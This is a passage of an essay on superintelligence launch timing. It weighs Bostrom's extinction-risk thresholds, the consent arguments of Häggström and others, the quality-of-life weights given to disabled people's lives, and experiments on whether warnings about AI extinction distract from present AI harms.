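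He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill about eight billion people, but it makes no difference that later generations would never be born.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today would live another 40 years on average. If the launch goes well, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people could expect to live about another 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives each person an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This exceeds 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

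A more general formula includes quality of life. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a weight from 0 to 1 for how good health is in that year. Let q₀ be the average weight before the launch and q₁ the weight after it, and let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after. Someone with a constant death rate of m can expect to live 1/m more years. Doing without superintelligence is therefore worth q₀/m₀ QALYs, and launching it is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if:

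x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If people gain only 20 years, living 60 more instead of 40, and their quality of life stays the same, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life also becomes twice as good, the threshold is 67%.

The 97% figure assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. If each year instead counts 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's threshold for launching now rather than never falls to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for very little.

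He also allows for people who value each additional year of life less than the last, noting that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. But his standard adjustment lowers the 97% threshold only to 93%, and someone who followed it would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for a doubled lifespan. I doubt many people would, so his adjusted thresholds are probably still too high for most.

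Bostrom has told critics that 97% is a result about life expectancy, not a level of risk he recommends, and the paper states that the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. This qualification matters because the formula does not account for how deaths are distributed across the population. It would produce the same result for a plan that was certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. One might reply that deliberately killing people is worse than allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead, but the formula does not include that moral difference either.

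### Launching now or later

People can also delay a launch while researchers make the system safer, although some people will die during the wait. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year. If p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the wait that gives people alive today the longest expected lives is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

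If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, they should launch at once. These are the results for a launch that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone today:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest waits, in the middle of the table, occur when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. At lower starting risks, launching at once is usually best under the formula. If the risk is 10%, waiting makes sense only if researchers can cut it by about a fifth each year, and if it is 3%, they would have to cut it by more than half each year.

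The best time to launch also depends on how people value the future. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If people also give later years 3% less weight each year, the best wait grows to about two and a half years, because the centuries they hope to gain matter less to them. But if, in addition, life after a successful launch is twice as good, it is best to launch at once.

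One of the model's simplifications makes waiting look too costly. An average of 40 remaining years implies a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. In reality, 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population, because most people are still far from old age. In the first few years, a delay would therefore cost less than a third as many lives as the formula implies. This matters most at moderate risks. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula favours an immediate launch, but with the true death rate it favours waiting several years. (For much longer waits the true rate would have to rise, since the people alive today would be getting older.)

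Bostrom's more detailed models assume that risk falls at different rates in different stages, rather than steadily. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it in their work. The best plan is often to reach that stage quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full release, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also recommends basing the release decision on test results instead of a date fixed in advance, so that repeated safety failures lengthen the pause. That works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

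Medical progress would also make waiting less deadly. Suppose people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years even without superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that it might then make sense to wait 50 years, since this would add no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does today. Specialised medical AI could therefore save lives now and give researchers more time to make powerful AI safe.

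Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, tests a six-month pause in an extended version of Jones's simpler model. The AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year and has a 1% yearly risk of causing extinction, which the pause lowers to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was worthwhile only if extra wealth kept much of its value and either the pause cut the risk to 0.9% or the planner gave later years nearly full weight. In the other cases, it lowered the value of the future by around 0.4%, because it delayed the benefits of faster growth and the planner gave later benefits less weight. The best result was a gain of about 3.3%, so someone who did not know which assumptions were right might reasonably choose the pause.

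### Better lives of the same length

Most of what AI now does for disabled people improves their lives without clearly lengthening them. If death rates stay the same, Bostrom's formula reduces to 1 − q₀/q₁. The following example uses invented weights and leaves aside the serious objections to scoring disabled people's lives this way.

Suppose that AI tools raise the quality of life of 16% of people from 0.6 to 0.8, while everyone else stays at 0.9. For someone who benefits, the threshold is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 25%. For everyone else it is zero, because they would bear the risk without benefiting. The average for the whole population rises from 0.852 to 0.884, which gives a threshold of 3.6%. The risk that the tools justify therefore depends on whose gains and losses are counted.

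Even 3.6% is too high if people could get most of the improvement more safely, because a fair calculation would credit a riskier model only with what it adds. Word prediction, captioning and speech decoding do not need new frontier models, and image description could continue with existing models. Suppose these safer tools alone would raise the beneficiaries from 0.6 to 0.75, so that a riskier model adds only the last 0.05. The threshold for that model is then about 6% for a beneficiary and 0.9% for the population.

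Delaying the tools loses much less than giving them up for good. If everyone has 40 years left to live, postponing the full gain by one year loses an average of 0.032 QALYs per person, out of about 35. The delay makes up for this loss if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points. People who benefit from the tools lose more, so for them the delay has to cut the risk by about 0.6 points.

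Now suppose the AI would prevent all of the 170,000 deaths a day. During a year's delay, 0.75% of humanity would die, so the delay would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. This is an extreme case, since no medicine could do so much so quickly. The calculation assumes that everyone who dies loses an equally valuable future, which is roughly right if the AI would have restored everyone to youthful health.

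Whether a real delay would reach these figures depends on how dangerous AI is and how much researchers could achieve in a year. If they could cut the risk by a tenth, the results across the plausible range would be:

| Existential risk before the delay | Cut from one year's delay | Worth a year without the assistive gains? | Worth a year of deaths that AI would have prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|
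| 0.4% | 0.04 point | No | No |
| 3% | 0.3 point | Yes | No |
| 10% | 1 point | Yes | Yes |

Nobody has measured how much safer a year's delay would make AI, so a tenth is only a guess. The middle row still shows how someone can reasonably support delaying a new image describer but oppose delaying a cure for everything. A delay that left existing assistive tools in use would be easier to justify than the third column suggests, because disabled people would lose only the improvements that depended on the new model.

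### People who do not exist yet

On an impersonal view, possible future people count as well, so the loss from extinction includes all the lives that would have followed. Suppose humanity could survive for another million years with about as many people as now. Losing one year of benefits would then forgo at most about a millionth of that future's value, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points. On the person-affecting view, the required reduction is 0.75 percentage points when the benefit is preventing every death.

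If researchers could cut the risk by a tenth every year, people who accepted this reasoning would wait until it fell to about one in 100,000, which would take almost 90 years from a starting risk of 10%. Bostrom made the general point in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, where he showed that very long delays to technology can, in theory, be best if they lower existential risk. He doesn't retract this in his 2026 paper, where he works out what follows if only existing people count and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

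Some people demand almost no risk without appealing to the interests of future generations. Bostrom discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI because they think superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone. If they are right, launching it would be a mistake even if we accepted risks of up to 97%. People who think a 10% risk is intolerable need a stronger moral premise, such as giving great weight to future lives or denying that anyone may gamble with other people's lives on this scale.

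In Jones's model, caring more about the future does not always mean accepting less risk. When he gives later years more weight and AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2. If future years count fully, it falls to zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, it rises to 91%. Fewer people die while the birth rate stays the same, so the population grows faster and the future with AI contains far more life.

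He also gives a version in which annual births stay fixed and life expectancy doubles. The population eventually doubles too, so someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing would accept up to a 50% risk. Both results assume that humanity can never get those longer lives any other way. If people could get the same medicine a century later with much less danger, a planner who cared about the distant future would almost always wait.

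Waiting also has dangers. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) weighs them against the risk from AI, aiming to minimize total existential risk. He guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, giving almost no reason to hurry. But a superintelligence that worked as intended might also protect people from engineered pandemics and other human-made threats. If those threats added more than one point a year, launching sooner would be safer overall. His figures are rough guesses, but the comparison shows why even someone who cares only about humanity's survival might not want to wait forever.

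Most people probably don't hold a pure form of either view. They care more about their own families than about people a million years from now, but they would still consider human extinction a tragedy beyond the deaths of everyone alive. Bostrom acknowledges that existing people may have such preferences. But his thresholds are based on what would give them the longest and best lives, so they may allow considerably more risk than people would choose to take.

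## Who may accept the risk on behalf of whom?

Casey Harrell agreed to the operation that put electrodes in his brain, and he took the risk and got the benefit himself. Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and risky surgery leaves out this kind of agreement. Superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk, most of whom would not have been asked. They also stand to gain very different amounts. Someone dying of ALS might gain a second life, while a healthy child can expect a long life anyway and could lose nearly all of it.

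### Less to lose and less time to wait

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable. They would lose less if it killed everyone, because they have fewer years left or worse lives, and they would gain more if it restored health and brought wealth. Many of them would also die waiting for the technology to become safer.

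How long it is worth waiting for a safer launch can differ greatly between people. Suppose a launch today had a 10% chance of killing everyone, and would otherwise give everyone lasting youthful health. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year would lose by waiting a year unless researchers removed the entire risk in that time. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying this year is about 0.07%, would gain if the risk fell by more than about 0.06 percentage points. The two could therefore want opposite policies even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

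Bostrom then brings in prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If badly off people have an interest in an earlier launch, and a planner gives their interests extra weight, the best launch date becomes earlier.

Giving more weight to people at higher risk of death raises the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify delaying AI, as some invented figures show. Suppose a tenth of humanity has a 5% yearly risk of death, and everyone else's risk is low enough to keep the average at 0.75%. If everyone counts equally, delaying an AI that would prevent every death by a year is justified only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. If each person in the higher-risk tenth counts three times as much as anyone else, the required cut rises to about 1.5 points.

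Bostrom argues that poor people have fewer years left on average than rich people, and so less reason to wait, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and the gap narrows but does not close when only the years people have left are counted.

His argument works only if the benefits reach the people who count for more. He leaves aside most questions about who would gain from AI, such as whether citizens of the leading country would gain the most. If rejuvenation cost as much as a speech implant, poor people would share the risk of extinction immediately but might wait decades for the treatment.

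Bostrom also judges how fortunate people are by how they would fare without superintelligence. A ten-year-old girl in a rich country counts as fortunate because she will probably live into her eighties. But if a launch goes wrong, she dies at ten, with far less life than most people get today. A prioritarian who judges fortune by how lives turn out would give her death extra weight, which is a reason to wait. So the prioritarian case for speed depends partly on whether the planner considers people's prospects without superintelligence or how their lives actually turn out.

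### Is seventy years enough?

Prioritarians also have to decide whether an old person is worse off than a young one. Bostrom considers several answers:

| What makes someone fortunate | Who counts as worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having many years left | Old and seriously ill people | Earlier |
| Having already lived many years | Young people | Later, though perhaps not by much |
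| Having a long life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people, especially those around 80 | Earlier |
| Reaching about seventy | Young people, who might not get there | Considerably later |

People around 80 in rich countries may have the shortest expected total lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone.

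Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived should count against someone. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it for having lived less so far, since both would otherwise die at the same age.

The most serious challenge to his case for speed is what he calls the "full cup" view. On this view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer adds little, because a life can hold only so much. Superintelligence would then offer less, since much of its promised benefit is extra centuries of life. People over seventy would have little to gain or lose from extra years, while younger people could lose decades of life. The view therefore favours a much later launch.

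Bostrom replies that this view confuses old age with the things that often accompany it today, such as pain, loneliness and loss of autonomy. If a 75-year-old woman regained her youthful health and could expect many more years with her friends, he sees no reason those years should be worth less to her than to someone younger. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them consistently underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

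This is a good reply to anyone who thinks life after seventy is worth little. But it doesn't refute the claim that it is fairer to protect someone who has had ten years than someone who has had seventy good ones. Many people would rescue a child before an 80-year-old without thinking the older person's life had lost its value.

The hospital study also creates a difficulty for Bostrom's own argument. Its patients were old and ill, yet most valued their present lives almost as much as lives in excellent health. So even with little time left, they had more to lose than an outsider might suppose.

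### Consent to a risk nobody can escape

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares the decision facing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, over whether to release GPT-5 with that of a taxi driver at a drawbridge that is starting to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it, which would save them five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström acknowledges that a new model offers far more than five minutes, but it also puts far more people at risk. Altman, unlike the driver, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives were at stake. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without a catastrophe, but that does not show that the release was safe.

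The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent for taking such a risk without asking. Before the test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In their report, they judged this very unlikely but called for further work, and the test went ahead. The project was secret, so the public had no say.

Medical consent doesn't transfer easily to risks like these. A patient who refuses an operation affects mainly herself, but if a project that affects everyone needed everyone's consent, any one person could stop it. Häggström accepts that such a universal veto would halt technological progress. Taken literally, it would also forbid much of ordinary life, such as driving, which puts strangers at slight risk without their permission. Yet without a veto, some people have to bear a risk they refused. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström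 cites, argues that it would be wrong to call this informed consent.

Häggström concludes that the medical concept is a poor fit and calls instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent". This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He thought no such elections were taking place in 2025.

Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom and Amodei, asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. He also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what people want. He expects that the average person would think it crazy to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. He may be right, but he cites no survey on this question.

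Häggström's criticism is partly unfair, because Bostrom asks when a launch would be best for people, not who has the right to order one. But anyone who used Bostrom's thresholds to justify a real launch would need to answer that criticism.

In an election, American voters could approve a launch by American companies without anyone consulting the other 95% of humanity. A worldwide vote would be fairer, but no existing institution could hold one. Even if 60% of humanity agreed, more than three billion people would face a risk they had not accepted. Young children, who would have the most years to lose, could not vote.

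Consent can still be a useful standard despite these problems. Societies let people impose small risks on each other under general laws, and demand more agreement for larger ones. The neighbours of a chemical plant can move away, or sue the owners after an accident. Nobody could do either after an extinction, which is a good reason to require much broader agreement than usual.

People would also have to agree on a total amount of risk. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction someone would accept from AI, and that Aaronson sets his own at 2%. If every new model were allowed a 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases, an outcome that voters who approved the first release would not have agreed to risk at those odds.

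### People who die while others wait

Delay also harms people who did not consent to it. If superintelligence would have saved most of the people who die each year, those people would die because of a ban. Someone who demands consent for a launch but not for a delay needs a reason for treating the two differently.

Disease kills the people who die during a delay, while the developers would be responsible for the deaths from a failed launch. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. This distinction is less convincing when a government forcibly prevents others from developing a cure. But drug regulators routinely do something similar when they keep promising drugs off the market until trials are complete, and some patients die in the meantime. Most people accept this because elected governments gave the regulators their powers, and because untested drugs can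 kill too.

Another reason is that people can end a delay if it turns out to be a mistake, but cannot reverse extinction. That matters a great deal for humanity, though it does not help a patient with only a year to live.

Majority rule would not protect such patients very well. At any time, most voters are neither very old nor very ill, so they have more reason to wait. Bostrom points out that if such voters always control the decision, they might postpone the launch forever, because by the time they grow old, a younger group with its own reasons for waiting will have taken over. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned about a single global body with the power to set the date.

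People also care about more than their own survival. A grandfather might favour delay for his grandchildren's sake, while a young woman might want a faster launch because her mother is ill. Bostrom suspects that these concerns roughly cancel out, but he offers no measurements.

### How much is a disabled person's year worth?

Bostrom's formula for an acceptable risk uses quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so it needs a number for how good people's lives are now. Researchers often get such numbers by asking how many years of life people would give up to be healthy. If a person would trade ten years with a disability for six in full health, each year with the disability has a weight of 0.6. The people who answer are often members of the public who only imagine having the disability.

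Weights like these can affect who gets treatment. Ten extra years of life count as ten QALYs for someone in full health but only six for someone with a weight of 0.6. An insurer that paid up to $100,000 per QALY would spend up to $1 million to extend the healthy person's life by ten years, but only up to $600,000 to do the same for the disabled person.

The National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, objects in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with a Disability* (2019) that inaccurate assumptions about disabled people's lives can have deadly consequences in medicine. There is good reason to distrust outsiders' ratings, because many disabled people rate their own lives higher than other people do, a pattern researchers call the disability paradox. A sighted person may imagine the shock of going blind when rating the life of someone who has lived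 well without sight for decades. The hospital study fits this pattern, since a patient who would give up at most one month in twelve gives their present life a weight of about 0.92 or more.

But someone who rates their life highly may still have much to gain. People adapt, and they may rate their lives partly against what they have learned to expect. Someone could be content communicating at two words a minute and still find that 56 words a minute transforms their life.

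American law limits the use of these measures. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. Israel and van Geertruyden write in *It is time to let go of the QALY's legacy of discrimination* that the council wanted Congress to ban the use of QALYs in both Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, a legal advocacy group, argues in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that relying on QALYs is already illegal discrimination. A letter signed by a kidney patients' group, AAKP, makes a similar claim under Section 1557, the part of the 2010 act that bans discrimination in health programmes. Both claims are advocates' interpretations of the law, not court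 rulings.

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which uses QALYs to assess drug prices, agrees that nobody should use them to discriminate, but argues that discarding quality-of-life measures means ignoring what patients experience. This matters especially for assistive technology, because a speech implant that let someone talk to their children but didn't lengthen their life would be worth nothing if only extra years counted.

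Correcting the weights would weaken one part of the case for speed. In Bostrom's formula, the worse people's lives are now, the more risk they should accept. If a tool raised someone's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8, the threshold would be 25%. If that person rated their own life at 0.85 without the tool and 0.9 with it, the threshold would fall to about 6%. So a planner who underrates disabled people's lives will accept too much risk on their behalf, and will also count their deaths in an extinction as a smaller loss than other people's. The argument from much longer lives hardly changes, because it depends on extra centuries of life rather than on how good life is today.

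Correcting the low weight that quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) give disabled people's lives can also strengthen the case for speed where people are dying. If a new medicine would save a disabled person's life, a low weight understates the harm of letting them die during a delay. QALYs may also miss benefits that have little to do with health, such as reading a private letter alone, and so understate the harm of delay further.

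A fairer calculation would count everyone's extra years of life equally and measure improvements in quality of life separately, using ratings from people who have the condition. Planners would then no longer conclude that a disabled person's death matters less than anyone else's, though they would still have to decide how much a better year is worth compared with an extra one.

### A cure, or a world that works

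The argument that sick and disabled people have the most to gain from superintelligence often assumes that they want a cure. Many disabled people want access more than a cure. On the social model of disability, a wheelchair user is disabled by stairs and inaccessible buses, so the remedy is to change the buildings and buses.

Radicati, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Disability Foresight Research*, asked 12 British organisations led by disabled people to imagine the next 20 years. The organisations wanted government bodies to adopt the social model of disability fully, and imagined futures with a minimum income, adapted housing and better public transport. One group imagined an independent regulator supervising AI that corrects employers' biases. The same group feared that people could use AI instead of British Sign Language until the language disappeared, and wanted a law to protect it.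 A technology that removes a barrier to communication could therefore also destroy something important to people who value signing.

The American survey by Silverman and colleagues found similar priorities. Disabled people tended to connect better AI with access, independence and control, while non-disabled people talked more about convenience. About 57% of blind and low-vision people suggested improvements to voice assistants, compared with 35% of sighted people. Some disabled people hoped that with self-driving cars, passengers with guide dogs would no longer be refused rides. But only 49% of blind and low-vision people who had ridden in one found it fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders.

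In a British poll for the Business Disability Forum, disabled adults said AI could improve access to healthcare information and communication (33%), education (32%) and support for independent living (31%), according to Workplace Journal's *Disabled workers call for inclusive AI design to unlock workplace potential* (2026). Another 20% did not think AI could help disabled people, and 18% did not know.

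These studies do not show that disabled people would turn down a cure. Someone who is asked how to improve Siri is unlikely to mention curing blindness, and the British workshops focused on subjects such as work, welfare and climate change. People's circumstances also differ. ALS is fatal, while a deaf person who signs may not think of deafness as an illness.

Still, the preference for access weakens Bostrom's argument as it applies to many disabled people. Most of what they asked for could come from money, better laws and tools that do not require superintelligence. A blind person who mainly wants accessible transport has little reason to accept a substantial risk of extinction, while someone with a fatal disease may have a strong reason to.

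### What the people most affected think

Disabled people have told researchers a good deal about their more immediate worries about AI. The consultancy nuom commissioned a survey of 2,000 British adults, reported in Clinical Services Journal's *Concerns new health tech could prioritise speed and efficiency*. Among disabled respondents, 65% thought AI in healthcare could put speed and efficiency ahead of the human support some patients need, and 37% worried about being left behind. Euan's Guide, a British charity that publishes disabled access reviews, quotes someone who feared the government would use AI to decide disability benefits "without human oversight". In the American survey, one person whose healthcare claim was refused by an automated system and then approved by a human warned against relying on AI "far too much, way too soon".

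These answers show that many disabled people want a human to be able to step in, but not how quickly they want companies to develop frontier models or what risk of catastrophe they would accept. There is no known survey of disabled, seriously ill or older people on these questions, so Bostrom and Häggström are both speaking for people whose answers they don't know.

Bostrom gives several reasons why people's stated preferences might not match their interests. People may be wrong about how dangerous AI is, for example, or give the answer they think others approve of. These are good reasons to inform people before asking them, but not to skip asking. The hospital study shows that even those whose job is to decide for old and ill people can easily misjudge what those people want.

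People's answers may also depend on how researchers ask. The British organisations were sceptical about AI in interviews, but the group that discussed it in the workshops imagined a very positive future after the researchers encouraged them to set aside present constraints. A good survey would therefore explain the main arguments on both sides and ask about several levels of risk. It would ask separately about better assistive tools and about cures, and compare people with fatal illnesses, people with stable disabilities and people with neither. It would have to reach people who can't fill in an ordinary online form. Silverman and colleagues wrote their questions in plain language and let people answer by phone or in American Sign Language.

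## Does public talk of one side weaken concern for the other?

What people tell researchers about AI may depend on what they have recently heard about it. Some critics think that warnings about extinction have already distorted the debate by drawing attention away from the harm AI does now and from who gets its benefits. Experiments give little support to the claim that warnings affect individual people's views in this way. There is better evidence that good news about a technology leads people to underestimate its risks, but it comes from technologies other than AI.

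### The distraction claim

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and three other ethicists (2024) argue that the idea of AI causing human extinction makes headlines so easily that people give it too much weight and neglect biased algorithms, misinformation and threats to privacy. They think it also distracts people from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly, especially with groups that have missed out in the past. The paper opens with a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare, who decides the earth is ending and panics, starting a stampede that a lion stops before the animals run into the sea. The ethicists think talk of AI and extinction could have a similar effect.

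They would still take existential risk seriously, but alongside what they call "X-Benefits", such as faster drug discovery and decoding brain activity to help very ill people communicate and move. They consider these benefits at least as likely as the existential risks, and warn that halting AI could deprive people of them.

Jecker and colleagues partly object to who gives the warnings. Technology companies profit from AI, so their leaders have a conflict of interest when they guide public debate about its ethics. The paper also cites a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines, which found that the guidelines mentioned preventing harm more often than doing good. That is weak evidence that the public neglects the benefits, because people write such guidelines largely to prevent harm.

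Other critics have been blunter. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, called such fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

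Jecker and colleagues offer little evidence that the distraction happens, and some of what they cite suggests it doesn't. In a 2023 poll of 1,600 scientists about AI in research, majorities worried about near-term problems, such as relying on patterns without understanding them (69%) or entrenching bias (58%). In an Ipsos survey of 31 countries the same year, 54% of people thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. These results would be surprising if warnings of extinction had crowded out everything else.

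### What people thought after reading the headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

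Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, along with the opening lines of each story. Two other groups read five each about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines, which were real, in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

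In the first study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter. In the second study they asked about the two separately, with likelihood covering the next ten years, and in the third they asked about all three. These are the estimated effects of reading the existential-risk headlines:

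| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
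| Impact of present harms if they happen | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some effects by chance, so they corrected their results for the number of tests. After the correction, only three effects in the table were statistically significant: the two increases for existential risk on the five-point scale, and the increase of 0.18 for present harms in Study 1.

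The headlines made people a little more worried about existential risk, by about a quarter of a point out of five. They did not reliably reduce worry about present harms, and in the first study they increased it. In Study 3, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Only one result fits the distraction claim. After reading about existential risk, participants in Study 2 thought present harms would matter less if they happened, a fall of 0.42 points. The effect narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted P = 0.051), so it deserves some attention. Study 3 was larger and found no such fall, which suggests that the earlier result was due to chance. But Study 3 had no British participants, so it could not have detected an effect specific to Britain.

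The experiments also have limits that more participants would not remove. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has heard warnings about AI for years. The control group read nothing, so the experiments do not measure what readers miss when one story replaces another. A newspaper that leads with a story about extinction may leave out one about insurance companies that use AI to refuse care. Its readers then don't learn about those refusals, even if the extinction story leaves their other views unchanged.

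People can also rate themselves very worried about everything, but a legislature has limited time. A committee that spends the spring on extinction will have less time for disabled people's complaints about automated hiring tests. An experiment with headlines can't show how legislators divide their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Hoes herself was fairly careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

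### Money and legislators' time

Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim as it applies to institutions. Critics say that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy.

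Legislation is the most direct evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The British government's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global problems, much as climate summits discuss warming rather than local air pollution.

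These examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while others warn about extinction, but not how much more politicians would have done without the warnings. To find out, someone would have to compare the number of hearings, bills and grants before and after periods of heavy coverage. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs may exist. For example, removing biased material from training data helps against discrimination but may do little to prevent loss of control.

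Their examples also concern harms, so they don't address Jecker and colleagues' point about sharing the benefits. Funding for speech implants or captioning could fall even while politicians pass many laws against deepfakes.

### Which messages make people want to act?

A different problem for campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe is that extinction seems to interest the public so little. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, unlike Hoes and Gilardi's ratings.

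Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it came only fourth.

The result for weapons suggests that people do not ignore every large danger. A weapon that killed millions may be easier to imagine than an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security at the time also contributed to the result.

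The test ranks messages against each other, so a low rank for messages about extinction does not show that they leave people unmoved. Nor does it show that anyone who chose a message about jobs would sign a petition. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One odd message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. No message was about benefits, so the test does not show whether people would campaign for better assistive technology.

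Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of messages about existential risk partly to people's reluctance to think about death, though they admit they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more worried after reading about existential risk, so they evidently did not shut the message out. They may not have thought there was anything they could do.

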